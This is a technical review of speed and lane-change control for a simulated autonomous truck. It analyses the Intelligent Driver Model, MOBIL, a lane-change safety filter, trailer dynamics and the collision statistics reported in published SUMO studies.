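Traffic researchers often call the IDM collision-free. Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, prove a version of this claim. If the two vehicles start with a gap between them, the leader never reverses and its braking has an upper limit, the gap stays above zero for as long as the equations have a solution. The proof also gives a minimum gap, which for a follower that starts no faster than the leader is the smaller of the starting gap and s₀√(a/(a + B)), where B is the leader's hardest braking. With Hoel's parameters and a leader that can brake at up to 8 m/s², the second value is 0.57 m.

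For the truck in the worked example, which is closing at 4 m/s, the guaranteed minimum gap is about 5 mm. The figure is this small because the proof drops most of the desired gap to simplify the mathematics, and the truck would normally stay much farther back. Still, a 5 mm guarantee leaves no room for measurement or braking errors.

The proof also sets no limit on how hard the follower brakes. It assumes that the truck immediately achieves whatever deceleration the formula gives, and that the gap and speeds are exact. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, point out that the formula contains no reaction time and so remains safe even with the time gap T set to zero. In theory, then, unlimited braking prevents the collision without the policy's time gap. A real truck has limited brakes that act after a delay,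 so its safety depends heavily on the time gap. Formal proofs about cruise control for real vehicles have to include the braking limit and the delay.

Very small starting gaps cause a different problem. If a stationary follower is 1 m from the leader and s₀ is 2 m, the formula gives 0.7(1 − 4) = −2.1 m/s² and the follower starts to reverse. In one example constructed by Albeaik and colleagues, the follower's speed goes to minus infinity after about 1.06 s. They expect such starting conditions mainly where vehicles change lanes or join from ramps. Simulators such as SUMO clip impossible values, but a clipped simulation no longer follows the equations in the proof. If a program replaces every negative speed with zero but keeps the negative value in its calculations, the vehicle also moves off too late, because the stored speed first has to rise to zero.

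### Sudden cut-ins

When a car cuts in, the gap shrinks instantly, and the IDM can brake harder than necessary. Kesting and colleagues simulated a car merging 10 m ahead of another, with both travelling at 80 km/h. Their equal speeds made the situation only mildly critical, but the IDM braked at 8 m/s², the simulation's physical limit.

With Hoel's parameters and a desired speed of 25 m/s, the same cut-in produces braking commands of 3.8, 14.8 and 32.7 m/s² for time gaps of 1, 2 and 3 s. A policy that selects the longest gap for safety therefore triggers the hardest braking. No truck can brake at 14.8 m/s², so at the two longer gaps the brakes would go to their limit, shifting the danger to whoever was following the truck.

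Kesting and colleagues' remedy, which they call the ACC model, makes a second calculation. It works out the acceleration that would just avoid a collision if the leader kept its current acceleration, and compares this with the IDM's. If the IDM brakes much harder than the second figure requires, the model settles close to the comfortable rate:

a_ACC = (1 − c)a_IDM + c[a_CAH + b tanh((a_IDM − a_CAH)/b)]

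Here a_CAH is the result of the second calculation and c, the "coolness factor", is 0.99. For the truck in the cut-in, a_CAH is zero, and the three braking commands become 1.7, 1.8 and 2.0 m/s². In the researchers' own test, the braking stayed within 2 m/s² and the car slowed to 69 km/h, compared with 68 km/h under the IDM. When the danger was real, with the following car approaching at 110 km/h, both models braked near the limit at first, but the ACC model's softer response let the gap shrink to 4 m, compared with 5.5 m under the IDM. The researchers report that engineers have put a version of the model into real test cars.

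The truck studies use the original IDM. The multi-objective study by Pathare and colleagues also uses the model's desired-gap formula to decide which gaps are large enough for a lane change.

### Mass, slope and engine power

Pathare and colleagues describe the speed controller as physics-based, but the IDM is a spacing formula that uses distances, speeds and accelerations and leaves out tyres, brakes, engine and mass. The cost study uses a mass of 40,000 kg to calculate the electricity cost, but not the IDM's acceleration. With the same set-points and traffic, the IDM would therefore give an empty truck and a full one the same command.

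Because of this omission, the formula can require more power than the engine produces. On an empty road with a desired speed of 25 m/s, Hoel's parameters require a 40-tonne truck to accelerate at about 0.53 m/s² at 17.5 m/s. With the cost study's figures for drag and rolling resistance, that takes roughly 420 kW at the wheels, but a 500-horsepower engine produces only 373 kW. Climbing a 3 per cent grade at 22 m/s takes 259 kW on top of the power needed for drag and rolling resistance. The engine could hold that speed, but its remaining power would accelerate the truck at only about 0.05 m/s², compared with the 0.28 m/s² that the formula gives.

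The multi-objective study accounts for this by limiting its 44-tonne truck's acceleration to 0.1 m/s². At 25 m/s on a flat road, that takes about 231 kW, well within the capacity of a 500-horsepower engine. However, the IDM's maximum acceleration parameter, a, also scales the response to a short gap. Reducing a from 0.7 to 0.1 m/s² cuts the braking after the 10 m cut-in from 3.8 to 0.55 m/s² with a 1 s setting. Lowering a to suit a weak engine therefore also weakens the truck's reaction to a car directly in front of it. Separate limits for the engine and the gap response would avoid this.

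On a real truck, another controller has to convert the IDM's acceleration command into engine torque and brake pressure. It can measure the truck's response and correct for load and slope until the engine or brakes reach their limit. The SUMO experiments leave this controller out, so they don't show how well it would track the IDM's commands.

The IDM also omits delay. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* treats the response time of an ACC unit as negligible, which is reasonable for the calculation, but the engine and brakes take longer. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, use a control delay of 0.1 s for electric vehicles, 0.2 s for hybrids and ordinary combustion-engine vehicles, and 0.4 s for combustion-engine trucks, during which a truck at 25 m/s travels 10 m. Treiber, Kesting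 and Helbing, in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, found that reaction times and estimation errors destabilise models of this type, but that drivers can largely compensate by looking several vehicles ahead and anticipating how traffic will develop. The IDM in the truck studies responds only to the next vehicle.

### Is a one-second gap long enough?

Comparing stopping distances gives a rough answer. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for safe distances, uses the same kind of comparison. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s when the leader brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s², and the truck starts braking at 5 m/s² half a second later. These braking rates and the delay are assumptions, not measurements.

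The leader stops in 25²/(2 × 8) = 39.1 m. The truck travels 12.5 m before its brakes act and 62.5 m while braking, or 75 m in total. It therefore needs a gap of about 36 m, or 1.4 s. With a gap of 1 s (25 m), it hits the stationary leader at about 10.5 m/s (38 km/h).

The table repeats the calculation for other conditions, always with a delay of 0.5 s. The 6 m/s² in the second row is the braking limit in the multi-objective study. The last row uses a remark in *Longitudinal Deep Truck* (Albeaik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) that a truck's braking distance can double during a trip as its brakes warm up. The other figures are assumptions.

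| Conditions | Leader's braking | Truck's braking | Gap needed at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, flat road | 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 36 m (1.4 s) |
| Dry, flat road, simulated truck's limit | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 25.5 m (1.02 s) |
| 5 per cent downhill | 7.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 40 m (1.6 s) |
| Wet road | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 54 m (2.2 s) |
| Hot truck brakes | 8 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 98 m (3.9 s) |

A 1 s gap is too short in every row, though only by half a metre with the simulated truck's brakes. On the wet road, the truck needs more than 2 s, and with hot brakes, even 3 s is not enough. The policy cannot adjust for these conditions because its observations don't include the road surface, the truck's load or its brake temperature.

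A 1 s setting can, however, produce a longer gap. A truck with a desired speed of 25 m/s settles 38 m behind a leader travelling at 22 m/s. At that speed, 38 m is more than the 29 m it would need on a dry road but less than the 43 m it would need on the wet road. On a dry road, the danger is greatest before the truck has settled, for example just after another vehicle cuts in or the truck changes lanes.

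The assumed delay may also be too short, because the IDM does not use the leader's acceleration. When a leader 25 m ahead starts braking at 8 m/s², the formula with a 1 s setting initially commands only 0.8 m/s² of braking. A speed difference has to build up before the truck brakes harder, so the command takes about 0.7 s to reach 5 m/s². Any delay in the brakes adds to this. The ACC model would not react faster, because it is designed never to brake harder than the IDM.

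### Learning the speed controller instead

An alternative is to train the speed controller as well. Lin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with model predictive control (MPC) on a cruise-control task, using a simulated Toyota Prius. Each controller chose an acceleration between −3 and 2 m/s² ten times a second to hold a time gap of 1 s. Both used the same cost function, which combined gap error, control effort and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The benchmark was an optimiser that planned the whole drive at once.

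In the first tests, the car behaved exactly as the controllers' simple model predicted. In ordinary following, the learned controller's objective value (lower is better) was 5.8 per cent above the benchmark. It was 17.2 per cent above in cut-ins that left the car 10 to 20 m too close, which was outside the controller's training range. MPC with a 5 s planning horizon stayed within about 0.1 per cent of the benchmark in both, but it was sensitive to the length of the horizon. In one case, its objective value was 1,370 per cent above the benchmark with a 2.7 s horizon and only 2.2 per cent above with 2.8 s. The 5 s version took 182 s to compute that drive in Python, while the trained network took 0.7 s.

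The learned controller did better than MPC when the car no longer matched the model. With the truck-like delay of 0.4 s, MPC made the car oscillate, and MPC's cost rose well above that of the learned controller. Lin and colleagues then used a detailed model of a Prius following a lead vehicle that drove standard speed profiles. MPC's cost was higher than the learned controller's by 7.5 per cent in city driving, 22.2 per cent in aggressive driving and 52.2 per cent on the highway.

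The learned controller achieved a lower cost-function value than MPC but came closer to the leader on all three profiles. In aggressive driving it was at worst 2.2 m inside the intended gap, compared with 1.2 m for MPC, whose jerk was higher. The experiment also put MPC at a disadvantage. MPC's model omitted the delay, which a designer could have included, and the researchers left out hard constraints because they could not guarantee that the network would satisfy them. The ability to enforce a hard minimum distance is one of the main reasons to choose MPC for following another vehicle.

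Albeaik, Wu and colleagues tested learned speed control on real motorways. They recorded 24 minutes of a person driving a 500-horsepower Volvo truck and trained a neural network to predict how the truck would respond to engine and brake commands. Its predicted speed could be off by up to 1 m/s within 15 s. They used this type of network as the simulator for training a reinforcement-learning controller to follow another vehicle.

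On the road, the truck followed a passenger car with a target time gap of 1.5 s. Starting with a gap error of 1 s and a speed error of 2 m/s, it came within 0.35 s and 0.2 m/s of its targets in 15 s. An error of 0.35 s is almost 9 m at 25 m/s. In a longer run behind a vehicle whose speed varied, the truck's speed error stayed within 0.5 m/s. During a lane change, the radar briefly picked up a vehicle farther ahead, and the measured distance jumped. The IDM would be vulnerable to the same fault, because a longer measured gap immediately reduces its braking.

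These runs show that a learned controller can manage ordinary following on a real truck. They did not include an emergency stop or a conventional controller for comparison, and in training the lead vehicle always held a constant speed. Albeaik and colleagues acknowledge that learning gives up guarantees, such as limits on control error, that engineers understand better for classical methods. The system was also only partly learned, because the researchers could not operate the Volvo's brakes directly. Instead, they requested a deceleration and the manufacturer's software carried it out.

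More recent work has focused on what a truck's speed controller should optimise. In their multi-objective study, Pathare and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jia and colleagues that learns to control the speed of a battery-electric truck following another vehicle. The method also learns how much weight to give safety, efficiency, comfort and battery wear. Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose accelerations and lane changes for a whole platoon of trucks, with a separate policy for each balance of objectives. In Pathare and colleagues' own study, the acceleration limit of 0.1 m/s² means the truck needs 1,125 m to go from 20 to 25 m/s, more than a third of the 3 km test road.

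## Lane changes and the checks that permit them

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the truck's distance from only the vehicle directly ahead. A lane change puts the truck behind a different vehicle and in front of one that the IDM does not take into account. Lane changes therefore need separate checks before the truck starts to move sideways.

### From command to completion

SUMO's lane-change model, LC2013, normally decides whether a driver has a reason to change lanes (following a route, gaining speed, making room for someone else or clearing the overtaking lane) and whether the target lane has enough space, then calculates the sideways movement. The surrounding vehicles use the whole model, but Pathare explains that the truck uses it only for the sideways movement, because the learned policy starts the truck's lane changes. The truck thus bypasses LC2013's gap check, and the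 cost study describes no other check.

At a lateral speed of 0.8 m/s, a lane change takes 4 s. A truck 2.55 m wide, the usual legal maximum in the European Union, has 32.5 cm to spare on each side when centred in its 3.2 m lane. It starts to cross the line about 0.4 s after the command and clears its old lane after about 3.6 s. It therefore occupies both lanes for 3.2 s and travels 70 m in that time at 22 m/s. None of the policy's eight actions turns on an indicator in advance, so a driver in the target lane may get less than half a second's warning.

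The policy cannot abort a lane change because it makes its next decision only after the 4 s manoeuvre ends. In 2018, Hoel and colleagues used an agent that chose an action every second, while a steering model took 2 to 3 s to complete a lane change, so the agent could change its decision during the manoeuvre. When they trained it without a penalty for changing lanes, it kept requesting changes in opposite directions and drove between two lanes. Holding each lane-change decision for 4 s prevents this, but it also prevents the truck from returning to its old lane if a car behind speeds up.

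The truck's speed during those 4 s is less clear. Pathare and colleagues write in the cost study that cruise control is always active, but their diagram shows the IDM updating the speed only after a speed or gap command. The lane-change branch just runs the simulation for 4 s. If the program follows the diagram, the truck enters the new lane at the last speed it received, unless SUMO's built-in checks lower that speed.

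### What cruise control cannot repair

Even when the IDM runs throughout a bad lane change, it can correct only half of the problem, the gap to the vehicle ahead. Suppose the truck moves into the left lane while travelling at 22 m/s, and its new leader is 20 m ahead and 4 m/s slower. Steady braking of 0.4 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision, and the IDM will command at least that much.

If a car in the left lane is 25 m behind the trailer, travelling at 32 m/s, and its driver takes 1 s to react, 15 m remain and the car has to brake at 3.3 m/s². If the truck's cruise control is also braking at 0.4 m/s² to protect the gap to its new leader, the gap behind shrinks faster and the car has to brake at about 4 m/s². Accelerating the truck hardly helps, because at the multi-objective study's limit of 0.1 m/s² it gains only 0.4 m/s during the manoeuvre. A car that starts 10 m behind at the same speed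 reaches the trailer in 1 s, before its driver has reacted.

### MOBIL, the rule-based alternative

Researchers usually compare learned lane-change policies with MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"). *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL* (Treiber and Kesting, 2009) expresses both the benefit and the risk of a lane change as accelerations from a car-following model such as the IDM. MOBIL calculates how each affected vehicle would accelerate with and without the lane change, then applies two tests.

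The safety test concerns the new follower, the vehicle that would end up behind the truck. Its predicted braking must stay below a limit, b_safe. The incentive test is

ã_e − a_e + p[(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > a_th

where a is an acceleration without the lane change and ã the same acceleration with it. The subscripts stand for the vehicle changing lanes (e), its new follower (n) and its old follower (o). The politeness factor p sets how much the other drivers' gains and losses count, and the threshold a_th prevents lane changes for trivial gains. According to *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL*, politeness can also make a slow driver move over for a faster one behind.

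Hoel and colleagues set b_safe to 4 m/s², a_th to 0.1 m/s² and p to 0, so that MOBIL, like their learned agent, ignored other drivers' losses. With their IDM settings, a truck that has settled at 20 m/s behind a car and wants to do 25 m/s would accelerate at 0.41 m/s² in an empty left lane. That passes the incentive test. If a car is approaching in the left lane at its desired speed of 30 m/s, the result depends on its distance:

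- At 60 m, the IDM predicts that the car would brake at 6.8 m/s², so MOBIL forbids the lane change.
- At 100 m, the predicted braking is 2.5 m/s², and MOBIL allows it.
- With p = 0.2, MOBIL forbids it even at 100 m, because a fifth of the car's loss (0.49 m/s²) exceeds the truck's gain.

The limit with p = 0 is about 78 m. MOBIL's limit is conservative here because the IDM predicts early, hard braking when one vehicle closes quickly on another. A car 60 m behind could avoid the truck by braking steadily at only 0.83 m/s².

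MOBIL's standard settings suit a heavy truck poorly. If the truck's maximum acceleration is 0.1 m/s², as in the multi-objective study, moving into the empty lane increases its acceleration by only 0.06 m/s². This is below the threshold for changing lanes, so once the truck has settled behind a slow car, MOBIL never allows it to overtake. The threshold test compares accelerations at a single moment and ignores the higher speed the truck would reach a minute later. A learned policy can account for that later benefit, which is a good reason to use one for this decision. MOBIL's safety test does not depend on the truck's acceleration and could still be useful as a check on the policy.

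### The gap filter

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks*, an earlier version of their multi-objective study, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) added a different kind of check, a safety filter that applies a rule outside the learned policy. Before the policy chooses an action, the filter removes unsafe lane changes by giving them a large negative score, which makes their probability practically zero. It also removes left changes from the leftmost lane and right changes from the rightmost.

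The rules start from three times, which depend on the lane width w_lane, the truck's width w_truck and its sideways speed v_lat:

t_enter = (w_lane − w_truck)/(2v_lat)

t_exit = (w_lane + w_truck)/(2v_lat)

T_lc = w_lane/v_lat

For the 2.55 m truck these are 0.41, 3.59 and 4 s. The required gap is the IDM's desired gap with its own safety settings:

s_min(v, Δv) = s₀ + T_safe v + vΔv/(2√(a_max b_safe))

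Here v is the speed of whichever vehicle is behind, and Δv is the speed at which it is closing on the one in front. T_safe, a_max and b_safe replace the IDM's T, a and b. The filter uses the present distance s to each relevant vehicle to calculate the distance that will remain later, assuming that all vehicles keep their current speeds.

| Other vehicle | Time of the check | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
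| Ahead in the current lane | t_exit | s − (v_truck − v_ahead)t_exit |
| Ahead in the target lane | t_enter and T_lc | s − (v_truck − v_ahead)t_enter and s − (v_truck − v_ahead)T_lc |
| Behind in the target lane | t_enter | s − (v_behind − v_truck)t_enter |

The filter permits the lane change only if each of these distances is at least the required gap for that pair of vehicles. The table gives the rules in the later version of the study.

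### A worked case

The study does not list values for s₀, T_safe or b_safe. We assume 2 m, 1 s and 1.7 m/s² respectively, and take a_max as 0.7 m/s² from Hoel's IDM settings. The truck is 16.5 m long and travels at 22 m/s, and the other vehicles are cars 4.8 m long.

If a car ahead in the truck's own lane is moving at 20 m/s, the required gap is 2 + 22 + (22 × 2)/2.18 = 44.2 m. The truck closes another 7.2 m before it leaves the lane, so the filter requires 51.4 m when the lane change is commanded. The other results are calculated the same way.

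| Car | Distance that the filter requires | Space between the vehicles at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead in the current lane, 20 m/s | 51.4 m | 46.6 m |
| Ahead in the target lane, 24 m/s | 3.0 m | None, they overlap by 1.8 m |
| Behind in the target lane, 27 m/s | 92.9 m | 76.4 m |
| Behind in the target lane, 22 m/s | 24.0 m | 7.5 m |
| Behind in the target lane, 19 m/s | None | None, the car may be beside the truck |

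The two columns differ because Pathare and colleagues measure all distances between front bumpers, so the actual space is 16.5 m shorter than the measured distance behind the truck and 4.8 m shorter behind a car ahead. The earlier version describes the filter as accounting for finite vehicle dimensions, but the only dimension in its formulas is the truck's width.

For the car behind at 22 m/s, the missing length accounts for more than two thirds of the required 24 m. The fault is worse for the car at 19 m/s, because the closing-speed term is negative when the rear vehicle is slower, and here it makes the whole required gap negative. A car whose front bumper is 8 m behind the truck's front bumper is alongside the trailer, yet it passes the test, and the truck may steer into it. The earlier version kept the sum of the closing-speed and time-gap terms from falling below zero, so the required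 gap was never less than s₀, but with s₀ at 2 m this car would still have passed.

The study's text does not mention subtracting the vehicle lengths, and doing so would only partly fix this fault. The required gap for the car at 19 m/s would still be about −5 m, so a car overlapping the last 6 m of the trailer would still pass the check. The policy may also have learned to avoid such lane changes, since training penalizes collisions, but a safety filter should work even when the policy has not learned this. To fix the fault, the check must subtract the length of whichever vehicle is in front and never let the required gap fall below s₀.

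The choice of a_max matters almost as much. The study calls it the maximum acceleration but doesn't specify which vehicle's. Its truck is limited to 0.1 m/s². With that value, the filter requires 195 m to the car approaching at 27 m/s and 426 m to one approaching at 32 m/s. The simulation keeps traffic only within a 400 m window around the truck, so any car that fast would block the lane change. But the filter no longer requires any distance to a follower just 1 m/s slower than the truck.

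### Drivers who do not hold their speed

The filter checks the vehicle ahead in the target lane at entry and at the end of the lane change, but it checks the vehicle behind only at entry. During the lane change, the car behind, travelling at 27 m/s, comes 18 m closer if its driver maintains speed. This is harmless in the worked case, where the driver has over 70 m to slow by 5 m/s and needs to brake at only about 0.2 m/s².

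The car behind at 22 m/s is the more dangerous one. It can be as close as 7.5 m to the trailer when the filter permits the lane change, a time gap of a third of a second. If the car is accelerating at 1.5 m/s² to pass the truck, it closes that distance in 3.2 s, while the truck is still across the line. If the car holds its speed and the truck brakes at 1 m/s² for a new leader, the distance closes in 3.9 s. Repeating the rear check at 4 s would not help in either case, because the predicted distance never changes at equal constant speeds. The filter would have to account for some acceleration by the follower and some braking by the truck.

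The earlier version had an extra rule for fast followers. It calculated the time to collision, TTC, by dividing the rear distance by the closing speed. If this was shorter than the lane change, the follower's required braking had to stay within b_safe:

(v_behind − v_truck)/(TTC − t_enter) ≤ b_safe

For a car at 32 m/s whose front bumper is 30 m behind the truck's, the TTC is 3 s and the formula gives a braking requirement of 3.9 m/s². The trailer takes up 16.5 m of that distance, so the car would actually need to brake steadily at 5.3 m/s² after 0.4 s. If the full 30 m were free road, it would need only 1.9 m/s², about half the formula's value. The later version drops this rule and corrects a sign in the remaining rear check, which had added the distance that a faster follower gains on the truck instead of subtracting it.

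Neither version covers a car moving in from the third lane. When the truck moves from the right lane to the middle, a car in the left lane may move into the same space, but the filter checks only the nearest vehicles in the truck's current and target lanes. The policy's observations include other vehicles' indicators and lane-change states, so it could learn to wait, but no rule requires it to.

Hamze and colleagues' controller avoids several of these faults. It measures gaps from bumper to bumper and represents a neighbour that is already changing lanes as two vehicles, one in each lane. The target gap behind the truck is 5 m plus the distance the truck travels in 2 s (49 m in total at 22 m/s), with an added margin for sensor and prediction errors. A very large penalty applies if a faster follower could not brake to the truck's speed in the space available. A counter blocks new lane-change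 commands until the current one is complete, and a smaller penalty discourages another soon afterwards. The controller minimises the total penalty instead of forbidding poor gaps, so it can still choose one if every alternative has a higher total.

### Training without the filter

Pathare and colleagues tested the filter with an ablation, training with and without it. They compared the collision-free policies on each Pareto front and the costs of those policies, but not collision rates.

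With this choice of metric, the experiment provides little evidence about safety. A policy that collided in any of its five test drives could not enter the front, with or without the filter. The earlier version reports a failure rate of zero for every policy on its fronts, but this selection alone would produce that result. In principle, the fronts could look similar whether the filter prevented hundreds of crashes or none.

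Counting the discarded policies would be more informative. If the policies for 100 of the 500 tested preferences had at least one collision in five drives, and all policies were equally risky, the collision risk per drive would be about 4.4 per cent. Repeating the count without the filter would allow a direct comparison.

The ablation also combines two possible effects of the filter. The filter blocks bad lane changes while the truck drives, but it also changes what the policy learns, because the agent never experiences the blocked lane changes. Pathare and colleagues mention stable training and better use of samples as reasons for masking actions. To separate the effects, they could switch the filter off for a policy trained with it, and on for a policy trained without it. A sharp rise in collisions in the first test would mean that the policy depended on the filter.

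### Steering a real tractor and semitrailer

SUMO moves the truck sideways as a rigid block that reaches 0.8 m/s instantly and stops just as suddenly, which no real vehicle can do. A real lateral controller has to build up sideways speed through the tyres and then remove it. For a smooth, S-shaped path across a distance w in time T, the peak sideways acceleration is 2πw/T². The lowest possible peak is 4w/T², which requires constant acceleration to the midpoint and constant deceleration after it.

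| Duration of a 3.2 m lane change | Lowest possible peak | Peak on a smooth path |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.8 m/s² (0.08 g) | 1.3 m/s² (0.13 g) |
| 3 s | 1.4 m/s² (0.14 g) | 2.2 m/s² (0.23 g) |
| 2 s | 3.2 m/s² (0.33 g) | 5.0 m/s² (0.51 g) |

These figures matter because a loaded truck can roll over. A rigid vehicle starts to tip when its sideways acceleration, in units of g, exceeds half its track width divided by the height of its centre of gravity. With a 2 m track and a centre of gravity 2 m above the road, that is 0.5 g. Soft suspension and flexing tyres lower the limit by letting the load lean outwards, and engineers often put it at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 g for a fully loaded combination. A four-second lane change stays well below that. Hamze and colleagues use 2 s, which over a 3.2 m lane would bring such a truck to its limit even on the gentlest possible path. Their model has no continuous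 lateral control, so the simulated truck cannot roll over. Compared with a four-second change, theirs also halves the time that a fast car has to close in from behind.

The trailers' acceleration matters as well as the tractor's, because the effect of a sharp steering movement can grow as it passes down the vehicle. Rearward amplification is the peak sideways acceleration of the last trailer divided by that of the tractor. It is usually close to 1 for a tractor with one semitrailer, but can reach 2 or more in combinations with several trailers. At a ratio of 2, a smooth four-second lane change that produces 0.13 g at the tractor produces 0.26 g at the last trailer. Quick steering corrections tend to increase the ratio, so a controller that tracks the tractor's path very precisely may endanger the trailer.

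Off-tracking is the difference between the paths of the tractor and the trailer. If the trailer's wheels roll without slipping, its axles follow the coupling's sideways movement with a delay of about L/v, where L is the distance from the coupling to the axles and v is the truck's speed. With L at 8 m and a speed of 22 m/s, the delay is 0.36 s and the axles lag the coupling sideways by 29 cm, nearly the whole side margin in the lane. The axles then clear the old lane after almost 4 s instead of 3.6 s. In a queue moving at 10 m/s, they would clear it after 4.4 s, when the policy could already have commanded the next lane change. At high speed the tyres do slip, and the trailer can swing outwards past the tractor's path before it settles. The filter's exit time accounts for the truck's width but not for the trailer's delay or swing.

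Steering and braking also share the same tyre grip. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.15, the tyres can provide about 1.5 m/s² of acceleration in total. At the peak of a smooth four-second lane change, only about 0.8 m/s² remains for braking. If the IDM then commands harder braking, the wheels may lock, and the trailer can swing out or the tractor can fold against it. The Chalmers arrangement controls speed and steering separately, but a real truck would need a controller that coordinates them.

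In 2015 Nilsson, Laine and colleagues compared two ways of automating highway lane changes for long vehicle combinations, one based on a model of a human driver and the other on nonlinear model predictive control. Laine also co-authored the tactical studies, but these use SUMO's simple sideways movement.

Trucks need more cooperation from other drivers to change lanes in dense traffic, according to later work by Nilsson and colleagues that Pathare and colleagues cite in the cost study. If all vehicles travel at 22 m/s, a 16.5 m truck with a 24 m gap at each end needs 64.5 m of free road. Cars that follow each other at 2 s leave only 44 m, so a filter with correct gaps would keep the truck in its lane until another driver made room. The multi-objective study barely tests this, because its heaviest traffic is 13 vehicles in a 400 m window with three lanes, or one per 92 m of lane.

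In 2023 Börve, Murgovski and Laine developed a planner for forced lane changes, in which the truck cannot wait. As Hamze and colleagues describe it, the planner repeatedly updates both the truck's path and a prediction of how the surrounding traffic will respond. It must solve several nonlinear optimisations in parallel at every control step, and there is no formal guarantee that the updates will converge.

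## What happens to collisions when the layers are separated

The main evidence for separating the layers is a comparison of two control designs on the same simulated motorway. The comparison first appeared in *Improved Tactical Decision Making and Control Architecture for Autonomous Truck in SUMO* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2023) and again in the 2026 cost study, which supplies the figures below. The single-layer agent changes the truck's speed directly, while the two-layer agent sends set-points to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

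### Two designs on one road

Each truck had to drive 2,200 m among 15 cars. Pathare and colleagues trained both agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using the same observations and the basic reward. Once a second, the single-layer agent chose a speed change of +1, 0, −1 or −4 m/s and a lane command (stay, left or right). The two-layer agent chose one of its eight commands, and the IDM updated the speed ten times a second. The researchers then validated each design five times, with 100 drives each time.

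| Result | Single layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 70.6% | 97.8% |
| Crashed or left the road | 29.4% | 1.6% |
| Ran out of decisions | 0% | 0.6% |
| Average speed | 19.43 m/s | 18.56 m/s |
| Average distance covered | 1,668 m | 2,178 m |

The two-layer truck was 4.5 per cent slower than the single-layer truck, but part of that gap may come from the crashes. A truck that hits a slow car does not go on to follow it, so the single-layer average leaves out some of the slowest driving.

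The failure figures combine collisions with road departures. Separate figures would be useful because the IDM can prevent a rear-end collision but not a lane change off the edge of the road. The two-layer design also earned higher training rewards with the other two algorithms, Deep Q-Network (DQN) and Advantage Actor-Critic, but Pathare and colleagues report failure rates only for PPO.

### What 500 drives can establish

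A rate of 1.6 per cent in 500 drives is 8 failures. If every drive carried the same independent risk, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.7 to 3.1 per cent. For the single-layer agent, which had 147 failures, the interval is about 25 to 34 per cent. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The best estimate is an 18-fold reduction, but anything from 9-fold to 37-fold fits the data.

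The two-layer truck covered 1,089 km in total and failed about once every 136 km, with a 95 per cent interval from 69 to 315 km. The single-layer truck failed once every 5.7 km. Separating the layers therefore reduced failures per kilometre 24-fold. This is larger than the reduction per drive because crashes cut many of the single-layer truck's drives short.

These intervals may be too narrow. Pathare and colleagues do not specify whether the five validations tested one trained policy or five. If they tested one, the interval applies only to that policy, and another training run could produce a better or worse one. If they tested five, the failures may have clustered in some of them. In the extreme case, if one policy had all 8 failures in its 100 drives, the interval for the average policy would reach about 6 per cent, still far below the single-layer rate.

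Small counts also limit comparisons between versions of the two-layer truck. With the best cost-based reward, the failure rate was 0.8 per cent, half the rate with the basic reward. If that figure also comes from 500 drives, the difference is between 4 failures and 8. Two equally safe policies would differ by at least that much about 39 per cent of the time.

### Comparison with trucks on real roads

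In 2023, heavy trucks and buses in Michigan had 15,088 crashes in 6.52 billion miles of driving, or one per 432,000 miles (696,000 km), according to Michigan Traffic Crash Facts, the state's official statistics. The two-layer truck failed about 5,000 times as often per kilometre as these vehicles crashed.

The two rates are only loosely comparable, for reasons that pull in both directions:

- Official statistics miss minor crashes that nobody reports, while the simulation records every collision and road departure.
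- The simulated traffic is demanding, with 15 cars travelling at anything from 15 to 35 m/s around the truck. Real trucks cover long stretches with little happening around them.
- The Michigan figure includes buses and driving on city streets with junctions and pedestrians, which the simulated motorway does not have.
- Responsibility is hard to compare. FMCSA, the US agency that regulates trucking, notes that the main federal crash databases do not record causation or fault.

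The simulated failure rate also does not distinguish a scrape from a fatal crash, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's page *Large trucks* reports that large-truck drivers were involved in 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2023.

These differences could explain much of the 5,000-fold gap, but nobody has measured how much. A more useful benchmark would be SUMO's own driver model, tested in the same truck on the same 500 drives. Pathare and colleagues ran that model to compare operating costs, but they did not publish its failure rate.

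Even with perfectly realistic traffic, 500 drives would be far too few to show that the truck matches the Michigan rate. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2.1 million km without a crash, or roughly 950,000 of these drives.

### What else changed between the designs

Several other things changed along with the number of layers, and each could have prevented crashes. The most obvious is adaptive cruise control, which is always on in the two-layer truck. The IDM brakes for a slower vehicle from the first training drive, whereas the single-layer agent has to learn from crashes to brake when the gap shrinks.

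The control interval also changed, from 1 s in the single-layer design to 0.1 s in the two-layer design. With a 1 s interval, a truck closing on a car at 10 m/s gets 10 m closer between decisions. Pathare and colleagues shortened the simulator's time step by the same factor, which may have changed how the other traffic behaved. By default, SUMO's drivers update once per simulation step, so the cars around the two-layer truck could react to it ten times as often.

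When the two-layer policy sets a time gap, it stays in force until the policy changes it, but the single-layer agent has to choose a suitable speed change every second. The single-layer agent failed about once in every 305 decisions, which ended 29.4 per cent of its drives. It could brake by at most 4 m/s in one second, a limit the IDM formula does not have. It could also accelerate and change lanes at the same time, which the two-layer policy cannot command.

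Five further experiments would help to separate these causes.

| Experiment | Cause it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Single-layer agent with a 0.1 s simulation step but one decision a second | The finer simulation, including quicker reactions by other drivers |
| Two-layer truck with the IDM updated once a second | Fast speed control |
| Single-layer agent whose speed may never exceed the speed the IDM would choose | Automatic gap-keeping |
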